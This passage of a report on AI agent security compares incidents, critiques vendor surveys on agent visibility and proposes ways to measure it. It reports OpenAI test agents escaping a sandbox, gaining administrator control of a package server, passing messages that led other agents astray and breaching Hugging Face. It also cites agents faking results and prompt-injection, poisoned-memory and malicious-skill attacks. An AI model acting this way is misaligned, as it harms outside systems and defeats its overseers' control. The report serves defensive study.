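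| What happened | An outsider misused an integration's credentials | Researchers showed that an outsider could steer an agent | Agents exceeded their operator's limits | An agent exceeded its operator's limits, according to the operator |
| Starting point | The supplier's GitHub account | An email | A sandbox at OpenAI | A researcher's test environment |
| Data reached | Customer records and support tickets | Email and files that the employee could open | Internal data, credentials and private code | Sales and support records |
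| Time from first access to response or detection | 12 days until Salesloft revoked the tokens | No known attack | At most 5 days at Hugging Face; 11 at OpenAI | 5 days |
| Number affected | Possibly more than 700 organisations | None known | 41 processing machines; customers not counted | Not disclosed |
| Unknown flaw on the victim's side | None known in customers' systems | Yes | Yes | None reported |

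The times aren't strictly comparable. The Drift figure runs from the first use of a token until the tokens stopped being valid, rather than until somebody noticed. The intruder had also been inside Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier. The OpenAI figure starts when agents reached the internet, and the Hugging Face figure starts when one of Hugging Face's machines first disclosed its settings.

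An inventory of the victim's own agents would have been little use in the last two cases, because the agents belonged to somebody else. Hugging Face and WorkOS needed records of their APIs, stored secrets and service accounts. A company that inventories only its agents is preparing for attacks like EchoLeak, but not for attacks by somebody else's agent.

The victims also couldn't tell at first which kind of incident they faced. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before anyone connected it with OpenAI, and WorkOS initially mistook an escaped test agent for an attack. A victim's logs show which account did what, and possibly that software was choosing the actions, but not what the software's operator intended. In both cases the victim had to contain the intrusion before it could learn the operator's intent.

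Intent affects what the operator should fix. A filter for planted instructions might help against an email like the one in EchoLeak, but it wouldn't have stopped someone from using Drift's stolen tokens, or the first OpenAI agent from looking for answers, since no outsider had given that agent instructions. The messages that agents left for each other are less clear. OpenAI found that they led other agents to deviate from their tasks, so an operator should also treat text from another agent as a possible source of hostile instructions.

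### Mapping a route before anyone knows the flaw

The Hugging Face route depended on unknown flaws, but a defender could have mapped much of what followed by using MulVAL's method of adding hypothetical flaws. Suppose Hugging Face had assumed, before July, that an outsider could run commands on one processing machine. A map of that machine's permissions and the secrets it could read would have shown a route to the clusters, and from there to the internal network and the code.

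OpenAI could have done the same with Artifactory, its package server. If an attacker controls that server, a sandbox without internet access is two steps from the internet. OpenAI later followed this reasoning in a new design, which assumes that any single workload, service or server may be compromised.

Hugging Face's case also shows why defenders should block access at a point that several attack routes share. The agents had at least two flaws they could use on the processing machines, so repairing one would have left the other. If those machines had held no useful credentials and had no path to the clusters, the agents could not have gone much further by using either flaw. For Drift's customers, the equivalent protection would have been a token with access to fewer records. At WorkOS, taking the tool off the public internet would have closed the route even if the weak credential had remained.

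### What reports of incidents leave out

Investigators trace a successful route backwards, so they rarely count open routes that went unused. OpenAI found one such route by accident during the Hugging Face investigation. Before the break-in, an agent had replaced a trusted program image in Artifactory's cache with one that agents controlled. Any test machine that loaded the image would have run the agents' code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

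Most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face may have failed, but that would show how many attempts the agents made, not how many open routes they missed. Some attempts were probably repeats of the same idea. *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security vendor Token Security found that 65% of the chatbot agents it examined had never been used. Any access those agents have is a kind of unused route, but the figure comes from a company that sells a remedy.

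Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. In May 2026, OpenAI agents used six exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's own service. OpenAI described the episode in its August report and found no link with the larger break-in in July. It might never have looked for the May episode without that break-in. CX Today reports that Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real systems during security tests, and that OpenAI has found further cases involving exposed credentials.

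METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count combines several kinds of misbehaviour, and it can't be converted to a rate because it has no denominator. It also covers developers that keep detailed records of their agents. An ordinary company whose assistant forwards a file to the wrong person may not have the records to tell an attack from a mistake. Surveys of security leaders give incident rates, but those depend on what each company noticed.

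The hardest question is whether a map would have changed the outcome. WorkOS says better controls would have reduced or prevented its incident. But it had already moved most of its internal tools to a safer platform and hadn't yet moved this one. It may have known that the tool was on the old platform but not that the API was open, in which case a more complete record would have helped. Or other work may have seemed more urgent.

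OpenAI's staff knew about part of the route beforehand. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, responders to another alert found that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the paths it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

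OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists those signals among its main findings. The defenders had found the dangerous connection and repaired the flaws they knew about, but kept the connection. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant. With a better map, they might have removed Artifactory in early July instead of after the break-in, but someone with the authority to stop the tests would have had to see it.

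## Surveys of security leaders

Most evidence about how much security leaders can see of their agents comes from surveys, because few companies publish accounts as detailed as OpenAI's of what its staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in. Security vendors paid for most of these surveys, and the results are hard to reconcile. In one, 90% of executives were confident in their visibility, while 92% of security leaders in another lacked full visibility.

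### High visibility and unknown agents

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reports a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Among respondents, 82% had found unknown agents in the past year, yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. Sixty-five percent had experienced at least one agent-related incident. Forty-one percent had found unknown agents more than once, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). That title overstates the result, because the agents respondents found are no longer unknown.

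If both percentages refer to all 418 respondents, at least 50% reported high visibility and had also found an unknown agent, because 68% and 82% add up to 150%. That is about three-quarters of the people who reported high visibility. If a tenth of the respondents had skipped the question about unknown agents, 82% of the rest would be 74% of the whole sample, and the minimum overlap would fall to 42%.

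The Cloud Security Alliance describes the two results as a mismatch between perception and reality. But a company that regularly searches for agents will keep finding them, and the 18% who hadn't found any may include some of the organisations with the worst visibility, because they never looked. Respondents rated their current visibility but counted discoveries over a whole year, so some may have found unknown agents earlier in the year and improved their records since.

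The overlap doesn't settle the matter either. Among the 32% who didn't report high visibility, anywhere from 44% to 100% could have found an unknown agent, so the confident respondents may have found them more or less often than the others. It would help to know how each agent was found, because finding one in a routine scan a week after an employee built it is more reassuring than learning about it from a breach investigation.

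### What the other surveys asked

The Cloud Security Alliance ran two similar surveys for other vendors in the autumn of 2025. *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026) describes the one for Strata Identity, which sells software for managing logins and access. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes the one for Zenity, which sells security software for agents. Like Token, both vendors paid for their surveys and helped write the questions.

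Saviynt, another identity software vendor, published the *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026). For the report, the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed senior leaders at American and British organisations with at least 5,000 employees.

Okta, which also sells identity software, commissioned two surveys from the research firm Apprize360. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) compares executives with employees, and *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives.

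| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Visibility into agents | 68% high |
| Strata | 285 IT and security professionals | September–October 2025 | Whether the organisation has a registry of agents | 21% real-time, 32% not real-time |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | Ability to detect threats specific to agents | 16% highly confident |
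| Saviynt | 235 CISOs, CIOs and senior security leaders | Published January 2026 | Visibility into "AI identities" | 92% lack full visibility |
| Okta | 292 executives | March 2026 | Visibility into AI tools used across the organisation | 90% confident |
| Okta | 306 security executives | June 2026 | "I know where my agents are" | 47% agree |

### Why the visibility figures differ

Much of the difference comes from the surveys' different standards for visibility. A person could report "high" visibility to Token while suspecting that they had missed a few agents, but one missing agent would rule out "full" visibility in Saviynt's survey. The answers were much closer when people reported what they had found. In Saviynt's survey, 75% had found unsanctioned AI tools, and in Token's, 82% had found unknown agents. The two groups may have had similar experiences and described them differently.

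Vendors also choose which answers to combine into a single figure. Saviynt reports that 86% of organisations lack or don't enforce access policies for AI identities. That figure counts everyone who didn't choose the top answer, including 36% who had partial or limited policies and 8% who didn't know. If Saviynt calculated the 92% the same way, it may include organisations that can see nearly all their AI systems.

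In Okta's survey of security executives, the share who agreed that they knew where their agents were drops from 47% to less than 30% when Okta counts only those who strongly agreed. Okta also presents the 47% as confidence in identifying "all" agents, although the statement it prints doesn't include the word "all".

The Cloud Security Alliance summarized similar answers from two of its surveys very differently. For Strata, it reported that confidence was low, since only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. Another 35% were moderately confident, for a total of 53%. For Aembit, which sells access management for agents, the Alliance reported that confidence exceeded the maturity of the controls. The Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) bases that statement on the 57% of 228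 respondents who had moderate or high confidence in how they limited agents' identities.

Survey respondents can mean different things by "full" visibility. Security Today's *Only 44 Percent of Organizations are Fully Equipped to Support Secure AI* (2025) covered a survey by Delinea, an identity security vendor, in which 61% of more than 1,700 IT decision-makers reported full visibility into their machine identities, the accounts and keys that software uses. The following year, in Delinea's *90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity Controls for AI*, nearly 90% of more than 2,000 respondents admitted at least one gap in their visibility into identities. Visibility may have worsened as companies adopted more AI, but people may also be more willing to admit a particular gap than to rate their whole organisation as poor.

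The surveys also differ in what they count. Saviynt includes agents, copilots and applications built on language models as AI identities. Okta gives Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of agents, while its question about visibility refers to "AI tools". A broad definition makes complete visibility harder, but it could also make respondents more confident if they think mainly of the well-known products their company bought. In Strata's survey, 58% said they had between 1 and 100 agents, and the Alliance interpreted the answers about how many agents respondents had as a sign of confusion over what counts as an autonomous agent.

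Because the same research firm ran both Okta surveys, three months apart, the respondents' roles may explain part of the difference between 90% and 47%. Of the executives in the March survey, 91% led or oversaw teams responsible for AI, so many were judging their own work. The June respondents were responsible for security and had more reason to think about what they might have missed. The question and the mix of countries also changed, so the surveys don't show how much of the difference comes from roles.

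Okta argues that the executives' confidence is misplaced because 52% of the employees it surveyed had used AI tools without approval. This is good evidence that unapproved use is common, but it doesn't show how many of the executives were wrong. An executive can know about a tool that nobody approved, and Okta doesn't match the executives with employees of the same companies. The 52% also describes AI users rather than staff in general, because all the employees had used AI at work in the previous three months, and it includes any unapproved use, however long ago.

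Organizations may also know that an agent exists without knowing what it did. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents in Strata's survey had some kind of registry, but only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment. Another 46% could do so in some environments. In the Aembit survey, 68% couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

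Agents' use of borrowed accounts helps to explain this. In Aembit's survey, 43% of respondents said their agents used shared service accounts and 31% said they used human identities (respondents could give more than one answer). *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar results from a survey by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. It found that 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and that 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens.

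Questions about a particular record or task are more useful than requests to rate visibility, because a rating is a judgement. A respondent can check whether a registry exists, although that doesn't show whether the registry is complete. A respondent can also report that somebody was unable to reconstruct an agent's actions.

### Confidence in control and confidence in the work

Most of these surveys measured respondents' confidence in controlling agents. Strata's respondents rated their identity systems, and Zenity's rated their ability to detect threats. Only 5% of Saviynt's respondents felt able to contain a compromised agent. In the Token survey, 19% were highly confident that they fully retired agents they no longer needed. Among the executives in Okta's survey, 95% were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope.

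Confidence that an agent will do its work correctly is separate from confidence in the limits on its access. For example, a support manager may trust an agent to answer customers accurately without knowing which files it can open.

Research by Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, came closest to measuring confidence in agents' work. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI, and that many worried agents would have a negative effect. But low deployment may also reflect cost or lack of staff, and security teams' doubts about using agents in their own work don't show how other departments, such as sales, view theirs.

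Other results are easy to mistake for confidence in agents' work:

- In the Aembit survey, 73% expected agents to become vital within a year, which is a prediction about their importance.
- In the Token survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. The decision depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on how often people expect one.
- In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), most respondents were highly confident that their systems were ready for agentic AI at scale, which is a belief about the organisation's systems.

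None of these results compares respondents' confidence in their agents' work with how much those same respondents can see of what the agents do, so they can't show whether organisations trust their agents more than what they see justifies.

### Incident figures

The incident rates vary as much as the visibility figures. The table adds surveys from two more security vendors, Netskope and Trellix. Cybersecurity Insiders ran both the Netskope (2026) survey and Saviynt's. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Trellix survey of 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees.

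| Sponsor | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Trellix | An insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% |
| Token Security | An incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| Okta (executives) | An AI-related security issue or close call | 58% |
| Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Netskope | An AI near-miss | 39% |
| Saviynt | A security incident or contained near-miss | 33% |

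Trellix's figure includes any insider incident linked to an autonomous system, and Pogorelec points out that it doesn't show how many were serious. On average, respondents attributed 28% of their insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems, and the rest to employees and other trusted users.

The other rates don't rise as the questions get broader. Saviynt's survey counted near-misses and covered a wide range of AI systems, so its rate should probably have been at least as high as Token's if the respondents were similar, but it was about half. The two surveys may have sampled different kinds of organisations, or their respondents may have had different ideas of what an incident was.

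Among organisations that had an incident, 61% reported data exposure and 35% reported financial costs, according to Token's figures in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), a post on its website. Simko later writes as if these shares applied to all enterprises. If 65% of the whole sample had an incident, about 40% of the sample reported data exposure and 23% reported financial costs.

None of the affected organisations said that its incidents had no material impact. Respondents probably either left out minor mishaps or used "material" loosely, because otherwise some would likely have reported no material impact.

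In Zenity's survey, 53% of organisations reported that agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said this never happened, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Zenity's chief executive called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That goes further than the answers support, because a respondent who didn't answer "never" may have meant that it happened once.

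Organisations can report only the incidents they notice, just as they can count only the agents they know about. An organisation with good logs may therefore report more incidents than one whose agents act under employees' names, even if the first organisation's agents are safer. This makes a low incident rate hard to interpret.

### Who pays and who answers

Vendors benefit from survey results that make potential customers feel exposed, and they can present both high and low confidence that way. Saviynt presents its 92% as a "visibility crisis", while Simko presents Token's 68% as an illusion and then describes the Token product that finds hidden agents. A sponsor's interest can affect which questions are included and which results are put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

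Okta reports that organisations with advanced controls have fewer problems. Half of them said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all respondents. But respondents rated their own maturity, and Okta defined "advanced" partly as having automated, real-time access controls. An organisation that claims such controls will naturally claim to revoke access quickly, so the comparison is weak evidence that buying more controls would help.

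People who agree to take an online survey may differ from those who don't. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic survey, gives a fuller account of recruitment by naming the conference, meetup, online course and social networks through which the researchers found 306 people who build agents. This lets readers see that the sample probably favours enthusiasts. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) warns of the same bias in its own voluntary survey, because people interested in AI were more likely to take part.

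Respondents may also answer too quickly to check an inventory or ask a colleague. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action* is an invitation to a survey on the same subjects as Token's. It says the survey's roughly 29 questions take five minutes, or about ten seconds each, and offers a prize draw for gift cards and headphones. The Alliance's *Managing Access and Risk in AI-Enabled Environments*, an invitation to a survey on the same subjects as Aembit's, allows nine minutes for about 30 questions.

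Saviynt gives a margin of error of ±6.4 percentage points, which is correct for a random sample of 235. That margin covers only chance differences between random samples, not errors from the choice of respondents or the wording of the questions. Results for single countries are even less certain because the samples are smaller. Okta's survey of 306 security executives included about 43 Americans (14.1%) and about 26 Germans (8.5%).

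### Surveys by bodies that don't sell agent security

ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, sells training and credentials, including some in AI security. It therefore has an interest in people worrying about AI, but it doesn't sell software for controlling agents. ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit, governance, cyber security and privacy. The questions covered AI systems in general.

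In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 20% believed they could stop a system within an hour without a documented, regularly tested process.

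Some of the large group who answered "don't know" work in audit or privacy and may never have had to stop a system, so their organisation might be better prepared than they realise. Their answers are still informative, because a survey that asks only how far people agree with a statement gives them no clear way to say that they don't know, and some may choose an answer that makes them look either confident or worried. ISACA also found that 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

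The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK government's DSIT and Home Office, has the best sampling of these surveys. The research company Ipsos questioned a representative sample of UK organisations between August and December 2025. Of the businesses, 31% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those (about 7% of all businesses) had security practices for managing its risks. A third of the businesses using or considering AI had no plans to introduce such practices, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog.

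These figures include small businesses and companies that had only begun to consider AI, so they don't contradict Saviynt's finding that half of the large organisations it surveyed had at least partial policies for AI identities. They suggest that surveys of large companies can make businesses in general look better prepared than they are.

In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a cyber security breach or attack of any kind in the previous 12 months, rising to 69% of large businesses. Phishing was by far the most common type. Token's figure for incidents involving agents, 65%, is almost as high as the UK figure for all breaches and attacks at large businesses. Some of Token's incidents may have been agents' mistakes, which wouldn't count as breaches in the UK survey. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to apply Token's figure to companies in general.

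The UK survey doesn't cover how many agents an organisation has or what they can reach. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions new work by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to update their survey of AI in finance. These regulators could ask firms for the number of agents in their records and how many of those agents' actions they can trace. Those figures would be more useful than another confidence rating.

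## Comparing visibility with confidence inside one organisation

A company can replace its leaders' general sense of visibility with three measurements: the share of its agents it knows about, the share of the access on its map that proves correct when tested, and the share of agents' past actions that an investigator can reconstruct. Before measuring, it can ask leaders to predict these results and how often agents do their work correctly. Comparing each prediction with its result shows where leaders are overconfident, which the surveys of security leaders couldn't do.

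### The share of agents the company knows about

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many agents neither search found. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a company asks every team to list its agents, and the lists contain 120. A separate search of network logs finds 90 agents, and 60 appear in both sources. The teams listed 60 of the 90 agents in the logs, or two-thirds. If they also listed two-thirds of all the company's agents, the total is 180:

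120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The two sources contain 150 different agents (120 + 90 − 60), so the company knows of 83% of the estimated total. The 95% interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 161 to 198, so the share could be from 76% to 93%.

The formula assumes that an agent the teams missed is as likely to appear in the logs as one they listed. In practice, both searches tend to find the same agents, which makes the estimated total too low and the company's knowledge look more complete than it is. Suppose another 60 agents run inside suppliers' products, where no team thinks of them as agents and their traffic never crosses the company's network. The estimate is still 180, but the company has 240 agents and knows about only 63% of them.

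The same thing happens if one source feeds the other. Suppose the security team asks owners to register agents found in the network logs, and the owners add 20 of the 30 that were missing from the teams' list. That list now has 140 agents, 80 of them also in the logs. The estimated total falls to about 158, and the known share seems to rise to 95%, though nobody has found another agent. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured". A company should therefore save a copy of each list before staff use one to correct the other.

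A third source can help analysts detect dependence between sources, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. Even with three, the total may remain uncertain. When Jones and colleagues combined treatment, arrest and probation records to estimate the number of problem drug users in England, four models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Only knowledge of how the sources worked could help analysts choose between the models.

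Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too large. If the company failed to recognise 10 of the 60 shared agents because their names differed, it would count 160 known agents and estimate a total of 216. According to *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, people who enter or leave between counts also make an estimate too large. Because agents and their tools change quickly, the company should run both searches in the same few days.

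A random check avoids much of the problem with dependence. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) explains that the formula is valid when one source is a random sample drawn independently of the other. A company can't sample agents at random without a full list of them, but it could pick 30 teams at random and thoroughly search their devices, accounts, code and suppliers' products. If the search found 40 agents and the inventory already had 30 of them, the company would know about roughly 75% of its agents. It should choose the teams after closing the inventory, so that they don't register agents because they expect a check.

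If a random check isn't possible, the company can report a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes how to calculate one from a limit on how closely the sources are related. Suppose an agent's odds of appearing in the logs are one to three times as high if a team has listed it. The number of unknown agents is then between 30 and 90, and the known share is between 63% and 83%. The limit is a judgement, but stating it lets others challenge it.

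### The share of mapped access that proves correct

A tester can check each link on an access map. If the map shows that the hypothetical support agent can open the finance folder, the tester can put a dummy file there and have the agent's account try to read it. To test the refund link, the tester could send one cent to a company account.

Suppose the company tests 40 links chosen at random and 34 work as the map shows. The company can then estimate that about 85% of the map's links are correct, with a 95% interval of 71% to 93%. Some of the six failed links may depend on permissions that someone has already removed. Others may be false paths, which the agent has no tool to follow.

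The company should count each link once, even if several scanners report it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about software flaws. If the denominator were raw scanner output, an organisation running five overlapping scanners would get a worse figure than one running a single scanner well.

This measurement can't reveal missing links, because a map with only one link would score 100% if that link were correct. The company therefore also needs to check in reverse, by taking access found in live settings or the payment system's records and counting how much of it appears on the map. Missing links are usually more dangerous than false ones, as was shown when machines that MulVAL had classed as safe were taken over.

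Most links in a random sample will probably be routine, such as an agent reading a shared calendar, so the company should also test every link to payments, deletions and administrator rights. It should report those results separately so that they don't distort the results from the random sample.

### What an investigator needs to reconstruct an action

Reconstructing an action means establishing from records what the agent did, which account it used, what it had read beforehand and what happened afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how many actions are recorded and how much detail each entry has. A log might record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data that came back. One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If no log records approvals, nobody can tell whether a person approved a refund, no matter how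 many other events the logs contain.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose Agent-BOM, a graph designed for this kind of investigation. AgentRiskBOM lists what an agent can do, whereas Agent-BOM also records what it did during a task. It has two layers:

- **Static layer:** what the agent can draw on in any task, such as its model, prompts, tools, skills, code and long-term memory.
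- **Runtime layer:** what happened during one task, including the outside text the agent received, its goal, context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and the results.

Some edges join the layers, for example by linking an action to the tool it used or the memory it changed. Others link agents that exchanged messages or delegated work. Labels record details such as where content came from, whether anyone had tampered with it and whether a user confirmed the action.

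Li and colleagues designed the graph to answer six questions. The table applies them to a suspicious refund by the support agent.

| Audit question | Evidence needed for the refund |
|---|---|
| Where did the risk enter? | The text and sender of each message the agent read |
| How did it develop during the task? | The agent's goal and context at each step |
| Did it persist? | Changes to the agent's notes on the customer |
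| Did it spread to other agents? | Messages and delegated tasks |
| What triggered the dangerous action? | The values in the refund request and where they came from |
| What harm resulted? | The payment system's record |

An investigator starts at a suspicious point, here the refund request. They trace the edges backward to the agent's context, then to a note about the customer, and then to the email that led the agent to write the note. They also trace forward from the refund to the payment and look for other tasks that used the same note. They then check the path against a rule, such as one that forbids a refund if its amount came from an outsider's email and nobody confirmed it.

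Answering the question about persistence requires old versions of the agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that without a record of where memories came from and how the agent used them, an auditor can see only what the memory contains now.

Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four attacks, using the assistant OpenClaw with GPT-5.

| Scenario | What happened | What the audit connected |
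|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | The agent stored a deletion command as a maintenance rule and carried it out in a later session | The original input, the stored rule and the deleted workspace |
| Malicious skill | A supposed weather skill read private files and sent data to an outsider | The skill's code, the agent's use of it and the data transfer |
| Altered message | An attacker changed one agent's task, and that agent passed the change to another | The altered message and both agents' changed goals |
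| False authority | A malicious agent got another to store a rule that it could send email without confirmation | The malicious prompt, the stored rule and the later email |

The graph connected the steps in all four cases. But Li and colleagues staged the attacks themselves and knew what to look for, and they give no results for harmless sessions. The tests therefore don't show how often an audit would blame an innocent action. They had also added recording to OpenClaw, including at the point where it assembles the model's prompt, and they acknowledge that the graph will be incomplete if an agent's software exposes only coarse logs.

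### A sample of 20 actions

A company can test how well its existing records work without building Agent-BOM. It can choose 20 past actions at random and ask an investigator to answer whichever of the six questions apply. If the investigator can reconstruct 12 of them, the rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. That would be enough to rule out a claim that the company can reconstruct nearly everything. With 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to 50% to 69%.

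The company should sample actions from the records of the systems the agent affects, such as the list of refunds paid or emails sent, because a sample from the agent's own log could never include an action the log had missed. Some logs also record several actions as one. In one test in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), an agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through a tool that ran whole scripts, and the logs recorded each script as a single call.

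Investigators should cite the record that supports each answer, because a model can guess correctly without evidence. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave language models the saved records of simulated banking agents and asked which document an agent had cited. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table linking the agent's citation labels to documents. Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a document in 26 of those cases, and it was right in 22. A company that checked only whether the answers were right would have thought its records were much better than they were.

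With the table, the model gave supported answers in 24 of the same 28 cases. A simple program that matched the records gave the right answer, or correctly declined to answer, every time. Companies can use similar programs for routine matching and keep "can't tell" as a possible answer.

A sample drawn from target systems can still miss actions that left no lasting trace there, such as creating a file and then deleting it. Theodoro used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from every log. The test replayed recorded agent sessions while interrupting the programs that forwarded the logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run appeared in no log.

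When two logs were combined with a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs analysed. With the logs alone, it did so in only 10, because the same outage had removed actions from both logs. A company therefore gains more from a different kind of evidence than from another log that passes through the same system.

The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro increased the loss of records by a fifth for actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval barely widened, but it then contained the true number only 19% of the time. If a trusted gateway handles every action, numbering the actions and looking for gaps is simpler.

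Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 out of 300, or 90% instead of 97%. A company should likewise count the actions its investigators couldn't assess, or at least report the figure both ways.

### Comparing predictions with results

To measure confidence, the company can ask each leader to predict in writing how often the agents will complete a set of tasks correctly and what each of the three visibility measurements will show. The leaders should answer separately, before seeing any results. They should all use the same definitions, because a leader who thinks "known agents" means only those the company bought would be predicting a different number.

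People can misjudge even familiar behaviour. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI 33% of the time, but the actual rate was 47%. Security leaders may be better at predicting their own organisation's results, but the company has to compare their predictions with the actual results to find out.

A person or program should judge task success by checking the finished work, rather than relying on the agent's own estimate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Results also vary between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that comparing configurations reliably on long, specialised tasks takes about five runs of each.

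The table shows one security leader's hypothetical predictions alongside the results from the examples above and from a test in which agents completed 88 of 100 tasks correctly.

| Measurement | Prediction | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 90% | 88% | 80% to 93% |
| Agents known | 95% | 83% | 76% to 93%, if the sources are independent |
| Mapped access that works as shown | 90% | 85% | 71% to 93% |
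| Past actions reconstructed | 90% | 60% | 39% to 78% |

This leader judged the agents' work accurately but overestimated how much the company could reconstruct. The prediction for known agents was also too high, and dependence between the sources could make the real gap larger. The prediction for mapped access falls inside the interval, so the 40 tests don't show that prediction was wrong.

Each prediction should be compared only with its own result. Subtracting the 60% from the 88% would be meaningless, because one is a share of past actions and the other a share of test tasks.

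### Why the figures should stay separate

The three visibility results average 76%. A second company with the same result for mapped access would have the same average if it knew of 60% of its agents and could reconstruct 83% of their past actions. It would need to look for missing agents, while the first company would need better logs.

An average could also rise while the most serious problem got worse. If the first company found every agent but could reconstruct only half of the agents' actions, its average would be 78%. Multiplying the figures wouldn't help either, because they are shares of different things and their product wouldn't be the probability of any event.

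Nian and colleagues require a separate minimum for each measure, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. They don't say how high the minimums should be. A company could set higher minimums for an agent that issues refunds than for one that books meeting rooms. It should set them before seeing the results.

### Deciding what to do about a gap

Measuring the gap between visibility and confidence is useful when the result changes what an agent is allowed to do. In the example, the support agent works well enough to keep answering routine questions, but a person should still approve refunds until investigators can reliably reconstruct them. The company should also find out what was missing in the eight failed cases. If six lacked an approval record, adding that field might fix most of the problem.

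The other measurements call for different responses:

- **Too few agents known:** search the places that earlier searches missed, and make new agents register before they get credentials. Until then, limit access close to the data, because those limits also apply to agents nobody has found.
- **Too many errors in the map:** test links before relying on them to approve new permissions, and remove access that nobody can explain.
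- **Task success below the prediction:** give the agent simpler work or have a person check more of it, even if its records are excellent.

Leaders can also be too cautious. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose whether to give a task to AI. Workers who overestimate its success rate may rely on it too much, while those who underestimate it do more of the work by hand. If an agent and its records both turn out better than leaders predicted, the company could remove an approval step for actions that are easy to reverse. It shouldn't remove one only because the agent does routine work well.

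A random sample of past actions may contain no attacks. The company could stage an attack on a test copy of the agent, without telling the investigators how it began, and see whether they can trace it to its source.

### The cost of measuring

Each of these measurements takes staff time, but if reconstructing an action takes an hour, a sample of 20 takes about half a working week. A company could begin with the agents that can move money, delete records or read customers' data, and repeat the measurements after a major change.

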